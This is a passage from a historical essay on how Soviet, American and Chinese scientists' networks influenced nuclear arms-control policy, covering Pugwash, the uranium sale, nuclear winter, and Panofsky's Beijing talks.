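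Meduza says the Black Sea experiment showed that START could be verified, but START contained no verified limit on nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships and submarines. In June 1990 the two governments made a political promise to deploy no more than 880 each. During the Black Sea visit, a senior Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, had told the Americans that Moscow would take nuclear warheads off its surface ships without verification if Washington did too. Cochran took this offer to General Colin Powell, who said no. In the autumn of 1991, with the Soviet Union falling apart, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev did almost what Karpov had proposed. They withdrew the nuclear cruise missiles from their ships and submarines, and nobody used the detectors to check.

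### The uranium sale

The most concrete result came out of workshops that the NRDC, FAS and a young Soviet diplomat, Sergei Kortunov, ran from 1990 on what to do with the material inside unwanted warheads. At the one in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on the uranium market, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. The Soviet economy was collapsing, and unpaid workers might sell weapons uranium on the black market. Neff proposed that Moscow dilute the uranium until it was fit only for power stations and sell it to the Americans as fuel. He then published the plan in the *New York Times*.

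Mikhailov, a weapons physicist, soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium, which von Hippel and his colleagues equate with about 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel that American nuclear power stations used in those years and earned Russia roughly $17 billion.

The path from Neff's idea to government policy is easy to trace. He took the idea to a minister who could act on it, and both states adopted it. Both also feared the theft of nuclear material, and each knew that the other did. But this was an easy case, because each government gained from the deal at once, neither gave up a weapon that it still wanted, and the minister Neff had to convince was also a scientist.

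### Nuclear winter

The theory of nuclear winter implied that a country's own weapons could endanger it. If burning cities would darken and freeze much of the world, a country that launched a surprise attack could starve even if no one retaliated.

In 1982 the scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests could cool the ground. A group of Americans that included Sagan added smoke to its own calculations about dust and published the results in December 1983. The smoke would absorb sunlight high in the air, heating the upper atmosphere and leaving the surface dark and cold. In the group's main case, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives, temperatures over land stayed below freezing for about three months and took about a year to begin returning to normal. Another case involved only 100 megatons, in 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, but still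 produced a vast amount of smoke because the warheads fell on about 100 cities.

Vladimir Aleksandrov and a colleague at the Soviet Academy's Computing Centre published a similar warning the same year. The press reported it as independent confirmation, and Aleksandrov later testified to Congress. But the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment, concluded that the Soviet work relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models. According to the agency, Soviet scientists privately admitted errors that made their results too severe, but kept repeating the official line in public. The CIA was not a sympathetic reader, but it was not writing for the public, and its point about the borrowed models is easy to accept. Two teams that run related models on the same figures for smoke will tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are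 right.

Those figures were the weak point, because the cooling depends on how much of a city burns, how much soot the fires make, how high it rises and how soon rain washes it out, and nobody can run the experiment. A 1983 study at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, reached results as grim as those of Sagan's group. According to a National Security Archive text that Portside (2024) reposted, it predicted that the northern hemisphere would lose at least 90 per cent of its light and that land would cool by up to 30°C. But Michael MacCracken, a Livermore scientist, told Retro Report that later global models still showed an effect, though nothing like Sagan's result. In 1986 GAO's *Nuclear Winter* called the theory plausible and listed large uncertainties about the war, the fires and the climate models. A 2023 National Academies report, quoted by Energy Skeptic, said that many details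 of the effects of soot remained uncertain and that the American government had not studied them extensively.

Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive. His military did not change its plans in response. In September 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* said that American planners still did not consider how much smoke and dust striking a target would produce.

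Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that in 1988 Gorbachev told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on him. Von Hippel says Gorbachev has also testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about the arms race. The 1988 remark should be discounted somewhat, since praising an American scientist to an American president was also a courtesy. In December 1984 the CIA had predicted that nuclear winter research would not by itself change Soviet weapons policy, but conceded that it didn't know what Soviet leaders privately thought. The CIA could not have allowed for Gorbachev, who took power three months later, but no one has tied a particular Soviet decision to the theory. In November 1985 Gorbachev and Reagan jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but Reagan had been saying that since the spring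 of 1982, before nuclear winter research had made any impression.

The prospect of nuclear winter probably strengthened a fear both men already had. It gave them another reason to avoid a war but did not settle how many weapons each should keep to deter one.

### Pugwash, pressure and money

Popular accounts of Pugwash often say that Gorbachev acknowledged its influence on him, and the best support for this concerns tanks. In the 1980s a Pugwash working group developed the idea of "nonoffensive defence", under which each army would be able to defend its own territory but not seize anyone else's. Kokoshin joined its discussions and became a leading advocate of the idea in Moscow. In October 1987, at his urging, von Hippel and three Western European members of that circle wrote to Gorbachev, proposing that both sides cut their tanks, artillery and strike aircraft in Europe to equal levels,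 well below what the weaker side then had. Gorbachev replied a month later that this was very much in line with his own thinking. In September 1988 an American group suggested that he begin by withdrawing 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. That December he announced at the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces in Eastern Europe by 5,000 tanks and 50,000 troops.

A reply of that sort shows that Gorbachev agreed, not that he got the idea from Pugwash. Von Hippel says he knew that Soviet reformers were using him as a foreign endorsement for proposals they already favoured. He also suspects that they invited him because the Federation of American Scientists sounded as if it spoke for all American scientists, when it had about 5,000 members. This is close to Boswell's view that politicians use experts to lend authority to what they want anyway. But Gorbachev had opponents at home, and outside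 support may have helped him to win. His adviser Kokoshin had learned the idea partly through Pugwash, so Pugwash reached Gorbachev through him, whether or not Gorbachev knew it.

Others say that none of this mattered much, because Reagan forced Moscow to give in when SDI confronted it with a technology race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt, more modestly, that the programme played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig found little to support the stronger claim. Soviet negotiators did not change their main positions between 1983 and their return to the talks in 1985. Most of the projects in the Soviet answer to SDI had begun earlier, and most of the others never got beyond paper, so the extra cost was small. SDI also gave the Soviet defence industry a reason to ask for more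 money and made missile cuts harder to agree. Westwick adds that Soviet leaders kept worrying about space weapons until 1989, which also doesn't fit the idea that scientists had talked them out of their fear by 1987.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, argues that the American nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, pushed the Reagan administration into arms talks earlier than it had intended. He also found that protest had little effect on the details once negotiations began.

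Economic decline is a stronger rival explanation. Soviet leaders worried throughout about the burden of military spending, which gave them good reason to want fewer weapons. But Podvig found that moving money from arms to civilian needs did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988. By then Gorbachev had already halted nuclear tests for eighteen months, dropped his demand that Reagan limit SDI before any agreement on medium-range missiles, and signed the December 1987 treaty that abolished those missiles. Money probably mattered more in the withdrawal of the tanks.

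While the United States went on testing, Moscow let an American environmental group bury seismometers next to the Soviet test site because Velikhov wanted it and Gorbachev listened to him. A shortage of money does not explain the decision, which the Soviet military opposed and the American government had not requested.

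## Why did scientists' networks move policy at some times and not at others?

In 1986 the Soviet Union, a secretive dictatorship, gave the scientists much of what they asked for, while the United States, a democracy with a free press, resisted them. Evangelista (1995), in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*, recalls that political scientists in the 1970s assumed cross-border networks would matter most in democracies and on subjects other than national security. On that view, Soviet arms policy was one of the areas where the networks were least likely to have influence.

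### The paradox of state strength

Evangelista (1995) argues in *The paradox of state strength* that the central control that kept most foreign ideas out of the Soviet Union also gave great influence to the few that got in. An idea from abroad must first get a hearing from someone with power and then win enough support for the government to act on it. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, describes these steps as gaining access to a country's political system and building a "winning coalition" inside it. In a centralised state a hearing is hard to get, but once the leader agrees, the rest of the government usually has to follow. In an open state almost anyone can get a hearing from some official or legislator, but almost any other can obstruct the result.

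Suppose, for illustration, that an idea in a centralised state has a 5 per cent chance of a hearing and then an 80 per cent chance of becoming policy, while in an open state it has an 80 per cent chance of a hearing and then a 5 per cent chance of becoming policy. The overall chance is 4 per cent in both, so the theory doesn't imply that centralised states are easier to influence. It does imply that influence there comes in bursts, because it depends on whether a few people at the top are receptive.

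The party archives show how tightly the Soviet leadership controlled which scientists could attend a meeting. On 5 January 1960 Rotblat wrote to Topchiev, the Soviet member of the Pugwash committee, to propose a meeting in Geneva on the technical disagreements that were holding up the test-ban talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy and the scientist Yevgeny Fedorov asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation. On 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter, the request went for decision to the Secretariat, the small body near the top of the state that ran the party's daily business.

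The American half of the 1986 seismic project needed only export licences, visas and permission to set up stations. Most senior officials disliked the project, but middle and junior officials made many of the decisions routinely. The licences for sensitive equipment, which might have caused a quarrel, therefore went through fairly smoothly, though the visas ran into trouble. Senior officials could not easily stop the project, but they were not going to adopt its aim as national policy.

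If the theory is right, scientists should have lost influence when the Soviet system opened up, and Evangelista found that they did. After 1989 Soviet members of the network could campaign more freely but were less able to get what they wanted. Military officers in the new parliament argued publicly for more nuclear tests as long as the Americans went on testing. In October 1990 the Soviet Union carried out a nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya despite protests from regional leaders in Arkhangelsk. The foreign minister, Shevardnadze, later wrote that "the directive does not work" unless the people receiving it share their leaders' interests or are bound by obedience and fear.

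The open system also gave a voice to people the scientists had never spoken for. In Kazakhstan, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a mass movement against the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. No test took place there after 1989, and Kazakhstan's president closed the site in August 1991. Velikhov joked about flying 100,000 Kazakhs to Washington to demonstrate at the White House, but the movement had no effect on American testing.

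Opponents of arms control could now form networks of their own. By November 1990 Keith Payne, an American supporter of missile defence, was citing a Soviet military journal as a sign that Moscow was starting to accept it. In January 1992 President Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States build a global missile defence together. Missile defence was still in dispute after twenty years of Soviet commitment to the ABM Treaty.

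The same people did better in the United States. President Clinton extended the halt to American nuclear tests in 1993, and Evangelista credits Paine, Cochran and von Hippel with much of that change in policy. Their influence grew as that of their Russian colleagues declined. But a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and in October 1999 only 48 of the 100 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Knopf found that American campaigners have the most effect when they put a subject on the agenda and when the Senate votes on the result.

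One problem for the theory, though, is Russia since 2000. Evangelista notes that if a state became more centralised again, networks should regain their force, other things being equal. Under President Putin power did move back to the centre, but scientists did not regain their influence. Centralisation makes a receptive leader more valuable to scientists, but the leader may not be receptive. In 2004 a Moscow court sentenced Igor Sutyagin, an arms-control researcher, to 15 years for passing information to foreigners, although he said it came from published sources.

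The structure of the state alone also cannot explain why Soviet policy varied before 1985. The state was about as centralised under Brezhnev in 1972 as in 1980, and many of the same scientists were active in both years. Yet Moscow signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, while in 1980 it was still testing nuclear weapons, still had an enormous army in Europe and was at war in Afghanistan.

### The other conditions

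The best explanation is probably that scientists' networks moved policy when a leader already wanted a way out of a problem. Khrushchev wanted a test ban, Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted a deal with Washington, and Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race he had inherited. Leaders can also change their minds after a shock. Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 probably influenced Gorbachev's decision to prolong his halt to nuclear tests.

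Risse-Kappen hesitates to call the Soviet reformers an epistemic community because they were united mostly by shared values, and because the state recognised their expertise only once Gorbachev came to power and began to rely on it. In Haas's definition, experts gain influence because their expertise is already recognised, whereas the Soviet reformers, whose opinions were contested, came to be recognised as experts at least partly because Gorbachev favoured them.

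Scientists also need someone the leader trusts, though that person doesn't have to know much about weapons. Evgeny Chazov, a heart specialist who treated Soviet leaders, co-founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War with the American cardiologist Bernard Lown in 1980. In June 1984, a little over a year before Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests, Lown called for an end to testing as a first step. The timing alone doesn't prove that his call influenced Gorbachev, but Chazov could get a message to the Kremlin more easily than most physicists could.

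The effect of years of earlier contact is harder to assess. It mattered for missile defence, where the Americans had to keep returning to the subject for most of a decade to change their Soviet colleagues' minds. It mattered much less for the uranium sale, which Neff proposed to Mikhailov at a workshop in a series barely a year old. Long acquaintance seems to help when scientists have to persuade someone, but they seem not to need it when they have a profitable offer.

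The successes differ from the failures most clearly in how much states would have had to give up under the proposal. The comparison below covers the main cases and ends with the aim of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

| Proposal | Did leaders already want a deal? | Route to the top | Cost to the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed seismic stations, 1962 | Yes, on both sides | Undocumented | Low | Moscow offered them, but no treaty included them |
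| Limits on ABMs, 1972 | Yes, on both sides | Heads of the Soviet Academy | Low if the defences did not work | Treaty, in force for 30 years |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Moscow yes, Washington no | Velikhov | Low | Stations built, no test ban |
| Verified limits on naval cruise missiles, 1989 | Moscow yes, Washington no | Velikhov in Moscow, Cochran in Washington | High for the American navy | No verified limits |
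| Uranium sale, 1991 | Yes, on both sides | Neff spoke to a deputy minister | None: Russia earned money | 500 tons diluted |
| Abolition of nuclear weapons | No | None | Very high | None |

The two cases from the late 1980s come closest here to a controlled comparison, because Velikhov, Cochran and von Hippel worked on both and Gorbachev was in power throughout. The detectors on the Black Sea worked well enough to support an agreement on some weapons, but the US Navy had something to lose from a deal, and the results didn't make Washington want one.

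Abolition is on the list because Pugwash largely gave it up in practice. Evangelista and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, American and Soviet delegates began to take nuclear deterrence as the starting point for their discussions. Some Japanese members, whose public had lived through Hiroshima and Nagasaki, saw this as close to a betrayal of the manifesto. Accepting deterrence also made Pugwash useful to governments, because a scientist who wanted to ban interceptors was asking a minister to give up one weapon and could promise that the country's main deterrent would be safer as a result.

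Four full or partial successes are too few to show how much each condition contributed. After 1985 the conditions arrived together, since Gorbachev wanted a way out and was also the reason Velikhov had access. It seems that a willing leader was necessary and that the scientists affected what such a leader chose to do. Without the scientists, Gorbachev would probably still have stopped testing, but he would have had no foreign seismologists to show the world.

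### What broke the contacts, and what didn't

Political crises damaged the networks, often because scientists cared about more than weapons. After Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak Pugwash group begged the central committee not to discuss the invasion at its 1969 meeting. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly.

The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did more harm. In January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the second SALT treaty, and the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and become the country's best-known dissident, had condemned the war. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy, and thousands of Western scientists pledged to boycott exchanges.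 The choice was awkward for them because the Soviet colleagues who could influence the Kremlin were the ones who had kept its trust, and many of them had not spoken up for Sakharov.

The break was short, and by 1983 Velikhov's committee was in touch with the Federation of American Scientists. Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986. In February 1987 Sakharov told an international forum there that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles. Others had been urging the same thing, so it is unclear how much Sakharov's speech mattered.

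Pugwash began in 1957, in a tense period, and the second wave began in 1983, in a worse one. But scientists who met in bad years changed little until a leader wanted better relations for other reasons. An old objection is that unofficial talks flourish when relations are already improving, and that the participants then take credit for the improvement. This is only half true of the meetings themselves, but the objection is much stronger when applied to their influence.

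### How long the results lasted

By 2000 Americans were arguing about missile defence again, this time over a system to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Fifty Nobel laureates wrote to Clinton that July urging him not to build it. Interceptors had also missed in two recent tests, and in September Clinton left the decision to his successor. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required, and the treaty lapsed in June 2002.

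The scientists had got a hearing, as the theory of open states predicts, and won a delay that lasted until the next president. The withdrawal also shows a gap in that theory, which does not account for how quickly an open state can abandon an agreement it was slow to adopt. Joining the treaty had taken years of negotiation and a Senate vote, but Bush withdrew without asking the Senate.

Bush's advisers knew the old argument about strategic stability but thought it belonged to a conflict that had ended. Knopf distinguishes factual learning, which is about what nuclear weapons do, from inferential learning, which is about what policy should follow. Knowledge of blast and fallout survives a change of government fairly well, but each new leader has to draw the inferences about policy again. In 2018 Knopf thought the habits that had kept nuclear weapons from being used were eroding under leaders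 such as Putin, Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump.

Events after 2002 are also a rough test of the scientists' warning. No arms race followed at once. Putin called the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia. Moscow declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on missiles with several warheads that had never taken effect, yet both countries went on reducing their deployed warheads for more than a decade. Then, in March 2018, Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater nuclear drone and other weapons designed to get round missile defences, and presented them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Critics of the withdrawal can fairly say that the reaction came, but late. Its defenders can reply that the relationship had collapsed over Ukraine by then, and that Putin had an interest in blaming Washington.

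Little of the rest of the arms control system remains. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles ended in 2019, when the United States left it and accused Russia of cheating. Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in 2023. New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Inspectors had not visited either side's bases since 2020. In 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, with interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden.

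Two results have lasted. The 1963 test ban still holds, probably because it let governments keep testing underground. No later president can undo the uranium sale, because American power stations burned the fuel years ago.

### How far to trust the record

Joseph Rotblat ran Pugwash and wrote many of the books about it. Historians who were not members have written more of its history since the 1990s, but Evangelista and colleagues note that the 2018 collection of studies on national Pugwash groups mostly left aside the question of impact, which is the hardest to answer. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, gives part of the reason: the meetings were private, and the organisation had a complicated structure and left no central archive. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, write of its "modest impact on world politics", which is much less than Rotblat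 or Millionshchikov claimed.

Evangelista worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, which few others had done. But the party papers he cites on Pugwash in 1957 and 1960 concern permission to hold or attend meetings, and do not show what leaders believed. For much of the rest he relied on interviews with Doty, Ruina, Rotblat, Velikhov and Sagdeev, the people whose influence he was trying to measure. They were well placed to know what they had told officials, but not what else had influenced those officials.

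The scholarship also leans toward explanations based on ideas. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars of the end of the Cold War had built "dozens of complex models" about the influence of ideas, but only a few bare accounts of the economic pressure on Moscow. An explanation that has been studied far more than its rival will look better supported whether or not it is true.

Evangelista tried to avoid choosing only successes. His book follows nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin, so it includes periods when the networks were weak and issues on which policy did not moderate. He also tested rival explanations where he could. The American negotiator Paul Nitze had suggested that Moscow accepted inspections because it expected to learn more from them than Washington would. Evangelista replied that this could not explain the visits to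 the Krasnoyarsk radar and the laser laboratories, since the Soviet side asked for nothing in return. His reply rules out Nitze's explanation for those visits, but it doesn't show whether Gorbachev would have opened the sites without Velikhov.

### Can a few successes pay for all the rest?

Supporters of unofficial diplomacy often concede that most meetings achieve nothing. They argue that the few successes are valuable enough to justify the whole effort, as a venture capitalist can lose money on most companies and still grow rich from one.

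Pugwash ran on very little money in the mid-1960s, and the savings it might have produced can look large by comparison. In 1964 Foster put the price of a major ABM system at $15 billion to $20 billion. If scientists raised the chance of avoiding one such system by one percentage point, the expected saving was at least $150 million for one country, before counting any reduction in the risk of war.

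But the $150 million figure holds only if the country would otherwise have built the system, which is doubtful if its engineers already thought it would fail. It also covers only the dialogue that got a chance to influence policy. If one series of talks in a hundred gets such a chance, the average falls to $1.5 million per series, and at one in a thousand it is $150,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because people write memoirs about successful meetings and leave almost no record of the others. Failed efforts can also do harm. Velikhov's enthusiasm for detecting warheads from miles away led Gorbachev to announce a breakthrough that had not happened.

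Venture capitalists also reduce their risk by investing in many companies whose prospects are independent. Funding many dialogues between Washington and Moscow gave less protection, because their prospects rose and fell together, depending on who was in the Kremlin and the White House, so ten dialogues in a bad decade were not much better than one.

This weakens the case for holding many meetings, but it leaves a good case for keeping a few going. A network takes time to build, and nobody can predict when a receptive leader will appear. In 1983 Velikhov and von Hippel had no reason to expect Gorbachev, but they already knew each other by the time he took office. Long-term funding for such networks is hard to find. *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista, 2025) describes a golden age of private foundation support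 in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by a decline after the Cold War. The foundations cut back while Washington and Moscow were still signing treaties.

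## How did Chinese scientists enter the arms-control discussion?

Chinese scientists missed most of the years in which Soviet and American physicists got to know one another. One Chinese scientist attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957, but Beijing soon stopped sending anyone and did not formally return until 1985. Chinese scientists began serious arms-control discussions with Americans in 1988, and many of the Chinese participants had helped build their country's nuclear weapons. Those talks are the nearest precedent for the meetings that Chinese and Western AI scientists hold today.

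### Zhou Peiyuan at Pugwash

In 1955 Russell wrote to the geologist Li Siguang, the leading Chinese representative in the World Federation of Scientific Workers, about the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Joliot-Curie wrote to him separately. Both men thought they were writing to a colleague. But according to Shellen Wu's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* (2023), which draws on the historian Gordon Barrett's book of the same name, Foreign Ministry officials took over the correspondence. They held numerous meetings about the manifesto and drafted replies in Li's name, and the discussion reached Premier Zhou Enlai's office. Li, who was ill, took no part, and Russell never got an answer.

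Beijing sent the theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan to the 1957 Pugwash conference. He had taken his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1928, and the premier met him before he left. At the conference he talked freely, without minders or translators, and got to know the American physicist Leo Szilard and the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant. He then wrote confidential reports for the Foreign Ministry on the people he had met and what they had said.

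Barrett (2018), in *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, used newly opened Chinese archives to show how closely the Communist Party managed China's participation in Pugwash. Senior officials chose the delegates, shaped their message and set their aims, much as Moscow did with its own scientists. They wanted to win over sympathetic foreigners and show solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they also considered opening a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. The idea was sensible, since Zhou Peiyuan met Wiesner, Kennedy's future science adviser, at the Moscow conference that year.

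China then withdrew from Pugwash, which Barrett attributes largely to the bomb. He argues that Beijing had used Pugwash partly to hide its nuclear ambitions, and that its first nuclear test, in October 1964, ended the pretence. In the review forum by Evangelista and colleagues, Krige objects that Western delegates served national strategies too, that owning the bomb kept nobody out of Pugwash, and that Barrett has no evidence that the other delegates were fooled. The breakup of the alliance between Beijing and Moscow also fits the dates better, since it was under way when Zhou attended his last conference in 1960, four years before the test.

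Chinese officials also had a very different view of the 1963 test ban, which Pugwash scientists counted among their successes. Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the physicist who organised the technical side of the Chinese bomb project, for a report on the ban, which Zhu titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that Washington and Moscow had already done nearly all the tests they needed, and that the treaty let them do the rest underground. China had not yet tested a bomb and needed to do so in the atmosphere. Zhu concluded that the treaty's main purpose was to stop China from getting the bomb. His conclusion had some basis, because Kennedy had hoped the ban would do that.

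For 25 years after 1960, China's official attitude to Pugwash ranged from ambivalence to open hostility. According to Barrett's chapter *Minding the Gap* (2020), Zhou and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin maintained personal ties until China formally returned. When Wiesner visited China in 1974, two years after President Nixon's trip to Beijing, he could look up Zhou, an old acquaintance.

### Thirty weapons scientists and one visitor

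The Americans found a better opening in particle physics than in Pugwash. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, was advising the Chinese government on its first large collider. He also chaired the arms-control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had held private talks with Soviet scientists during the 1980s. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) draws on Panofsky's diary and Chinese memoirs to reconstruct how he started similar talks in Beijing.

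On 23 May 1988 Panofsky met about thirty Chinese scientists and defence analysts. His only American companion was an undergraduate who took notes. The Chinese group included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and Hu Side, a leader of the institute that did much of the warhead design. Panofsky had written in his diary that the guest list was "somewhat frightening".

The Chinese scientists wanted to know how a private committee could work on such a subject. They asked who paid for it, and Panofsky said private foundations did. They asked whether its advice influenced the American government, and he said he couldn't be certain. One of them pointed out that only the state could pay for such a group in China, so its members would not be speaking as independent scientists, "and you wouldn't want that, would you?" Panofsky replied that he had the same problem with his Soviet partners,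 but that informal talks were still worth having because both sides could brief their governments afterwards.

In the discussion, Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine and said that cutting the number of weapons to a quarter would not change much. The Chinese speakers instead explained their government's policy, including its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and none directly questioned any part of it.

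Zhu, who would largely decide whether the talks continued, had not come, so the physicist T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, arranged a lunch for him and Panofsky. Lee also wrote to vouch for Panofsky to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who still had influence over nuclear policy. The Nationalist government had sent Lee and Zhu to the United States together in 1946 to learn how to make atomic bombs. The Americans would not teach them that, so Lee stayed and became a particle physicist, while Zhu took a doctorate in Michigan and went home in 1950. At the lunch Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best, but he needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

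The first formal meeting followed on 7 and 8 October 1988, with six Chinese specialists and a full American delegation. Much of the discussion was general, but some exchanges helped the Americans understand Chinese policy. A hydrogen bomb uses a small fission bomb, called the primary, to set off its main stage. Hu explained that designers mainly needed to test the primary, which usually yielded less than 10 kilotons, so a ban on larger tests would have little military effect. Even a one-kiloton limit would permit useful experiments. He thought Washington and Moscow should instead cut their tests to one to three a year.

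Hu revealed in 2012 that the Chinese delegates had reported each night to Zhu, who suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky sat next to Zhu and began to tell him about the meeting, but noted in his diary that Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and the American academy's exchanges with China stopped. The talks resumed in October 1991 at Irvine, California, where Zhu led the delegation on his first visit to the United States since 1950. He had become chairman that year of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, whose members were all government employees. He declined to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms-control research.

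At Irvine, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons and that their only purpose should be to deter others from using them. This was a striking statement from someone who had spent his career building them, but it was close to official Chinese policy. A paper he co-wrote in 1992 is better evidence that his thinking had changed, or at least that he shared some of the Americans' ideas. In it he argued that a new weapon usually starts a new round of the arms race, and that scientists could show leaders when countermeasures would make a weapon pointless. American scientists had used much the same reasoning against missile defence.

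### What the talks left behind

The most lasting result was that arms control became a profession for Chinese scientists. In September 1990 Zhu called a meeting to expand the staff working on arms control, and he helped establish arms-control physics as a branch of applied physics, with its own students. Many of the Chinese specialists whom Americans later met had trained in this field. Wu Riqiang (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that these dialogues and others like them trained young Chinese scholars and helped each side avoid assuming the worst about the other.

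The two groups also compiled a Chinese–English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, published in 2008. According to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France presented in 2015. The work was useful because the usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also suggests intimidation, so an American who asked a Chinese officer to accept mutual deterrence could seem to be asking him to accept mutual threats.

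Panofsky believed his committee had probably helped to persuade Beijing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 by arguing that American and Soviet attempts to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, had failed. China had long insisted on its right to such explosions. According to the Acronym Institute, the Chinese delegation was still trying to exempt them during the test-ban negotiations that began in 1994, so the argument had not settled Chinese policy. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had resisted Panofsky on this point, later changed his mind, but he said this was because he recognised that the explosions would cause unacceptable pollution, not because of anything Panofsky had told him.

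### Did China learn, or only adapt?

In *Learning versus adaptation*, a 1996 article on Chinese arms control, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished two reasons a government might change its policy. A government learns when it changes its mind about what is dangerous or how to be safe. It adapts when it changes its behaviour without changing its beliefs, because other states have made the old policy harder to sustain. The two can look the same from outside, since in either case the government signs the treaty. The difference matters for building a shared view of danger, because a government that has only adapted has not come to fear the danger that worries its rival.

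Johnston's article appeared in January 1996, eight months before China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the signing is the best test of his question. Gill and Medeiros's 2000 study, *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, found a great deal of outside pressure. The other four recognised nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing by the time negotiations began. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995. People protested at Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that 158 states voted for the treaty at the United Nations that September and three voted against.

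In Beijing, the weapons scientists and the military argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign the treaty. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that the treaty would bring a calmer world in which the economy could grow. The leaders sided with the Foreign Ministry. Gill and Medeiros note that the leaders publicly justified the decision in terms of China's national interest, with little sign that they had come to believe in security through cooperation.

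China also tested much faster while it negotiated. Its 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996 averaged about three every 25 months, but it carried out six between June 1994 and July 1996. Wang writes that Zhu and his colleagues had persuaded the government to speed up the programme, once in 1986 because they expected a ban and again after 1992, when Washington proposed one. They were perfecting smaller warheads and a neutron bomb. On 29 July 1996, hours after the last explosion, Beijing announced that it would stop. China had finished its most important tests and then accepted a ban, which is roughly what Zhu accused the superpowers of doing in 1963.

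All this looks like adaptation, but Garwin, who belonged to Panofsky's committee for longer than anyone else, listed China's signature among the achievements of the dialogue. The best evidence for his view is Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel and Zhu's assistant, who had attended the 1988 meetings. In January 1994, while her colleagues in the weapons programme were asking for more tests, she wrote that a comprehensive ban was "an inevitable development". She then joined the Chinese delegation at the negotiations. But calling the treaty inevitable was a prediction about other states, and someone who thought the treaty a mistake could have made it too. Her later account of the negotiations, Stanford CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, gives motives that include economic development, the trend of the modern world and the fact that China already had an effective nuclear force, but the danger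 of nuclear testing is not prominent among them.

The talks may have made a test ban easier for China to accept, though neither side intended this. Chinese scientists who followed American thinking closely could see a ban coming and prepare for it, so it disrupted their work less. Leaders who knew that the most important tests were done could overrule the scientists more easily. But Beijing had promised in October 1993 to help conclude a treaty by 1996, so its leaders had probably accepted the idea before most of those tests took place.

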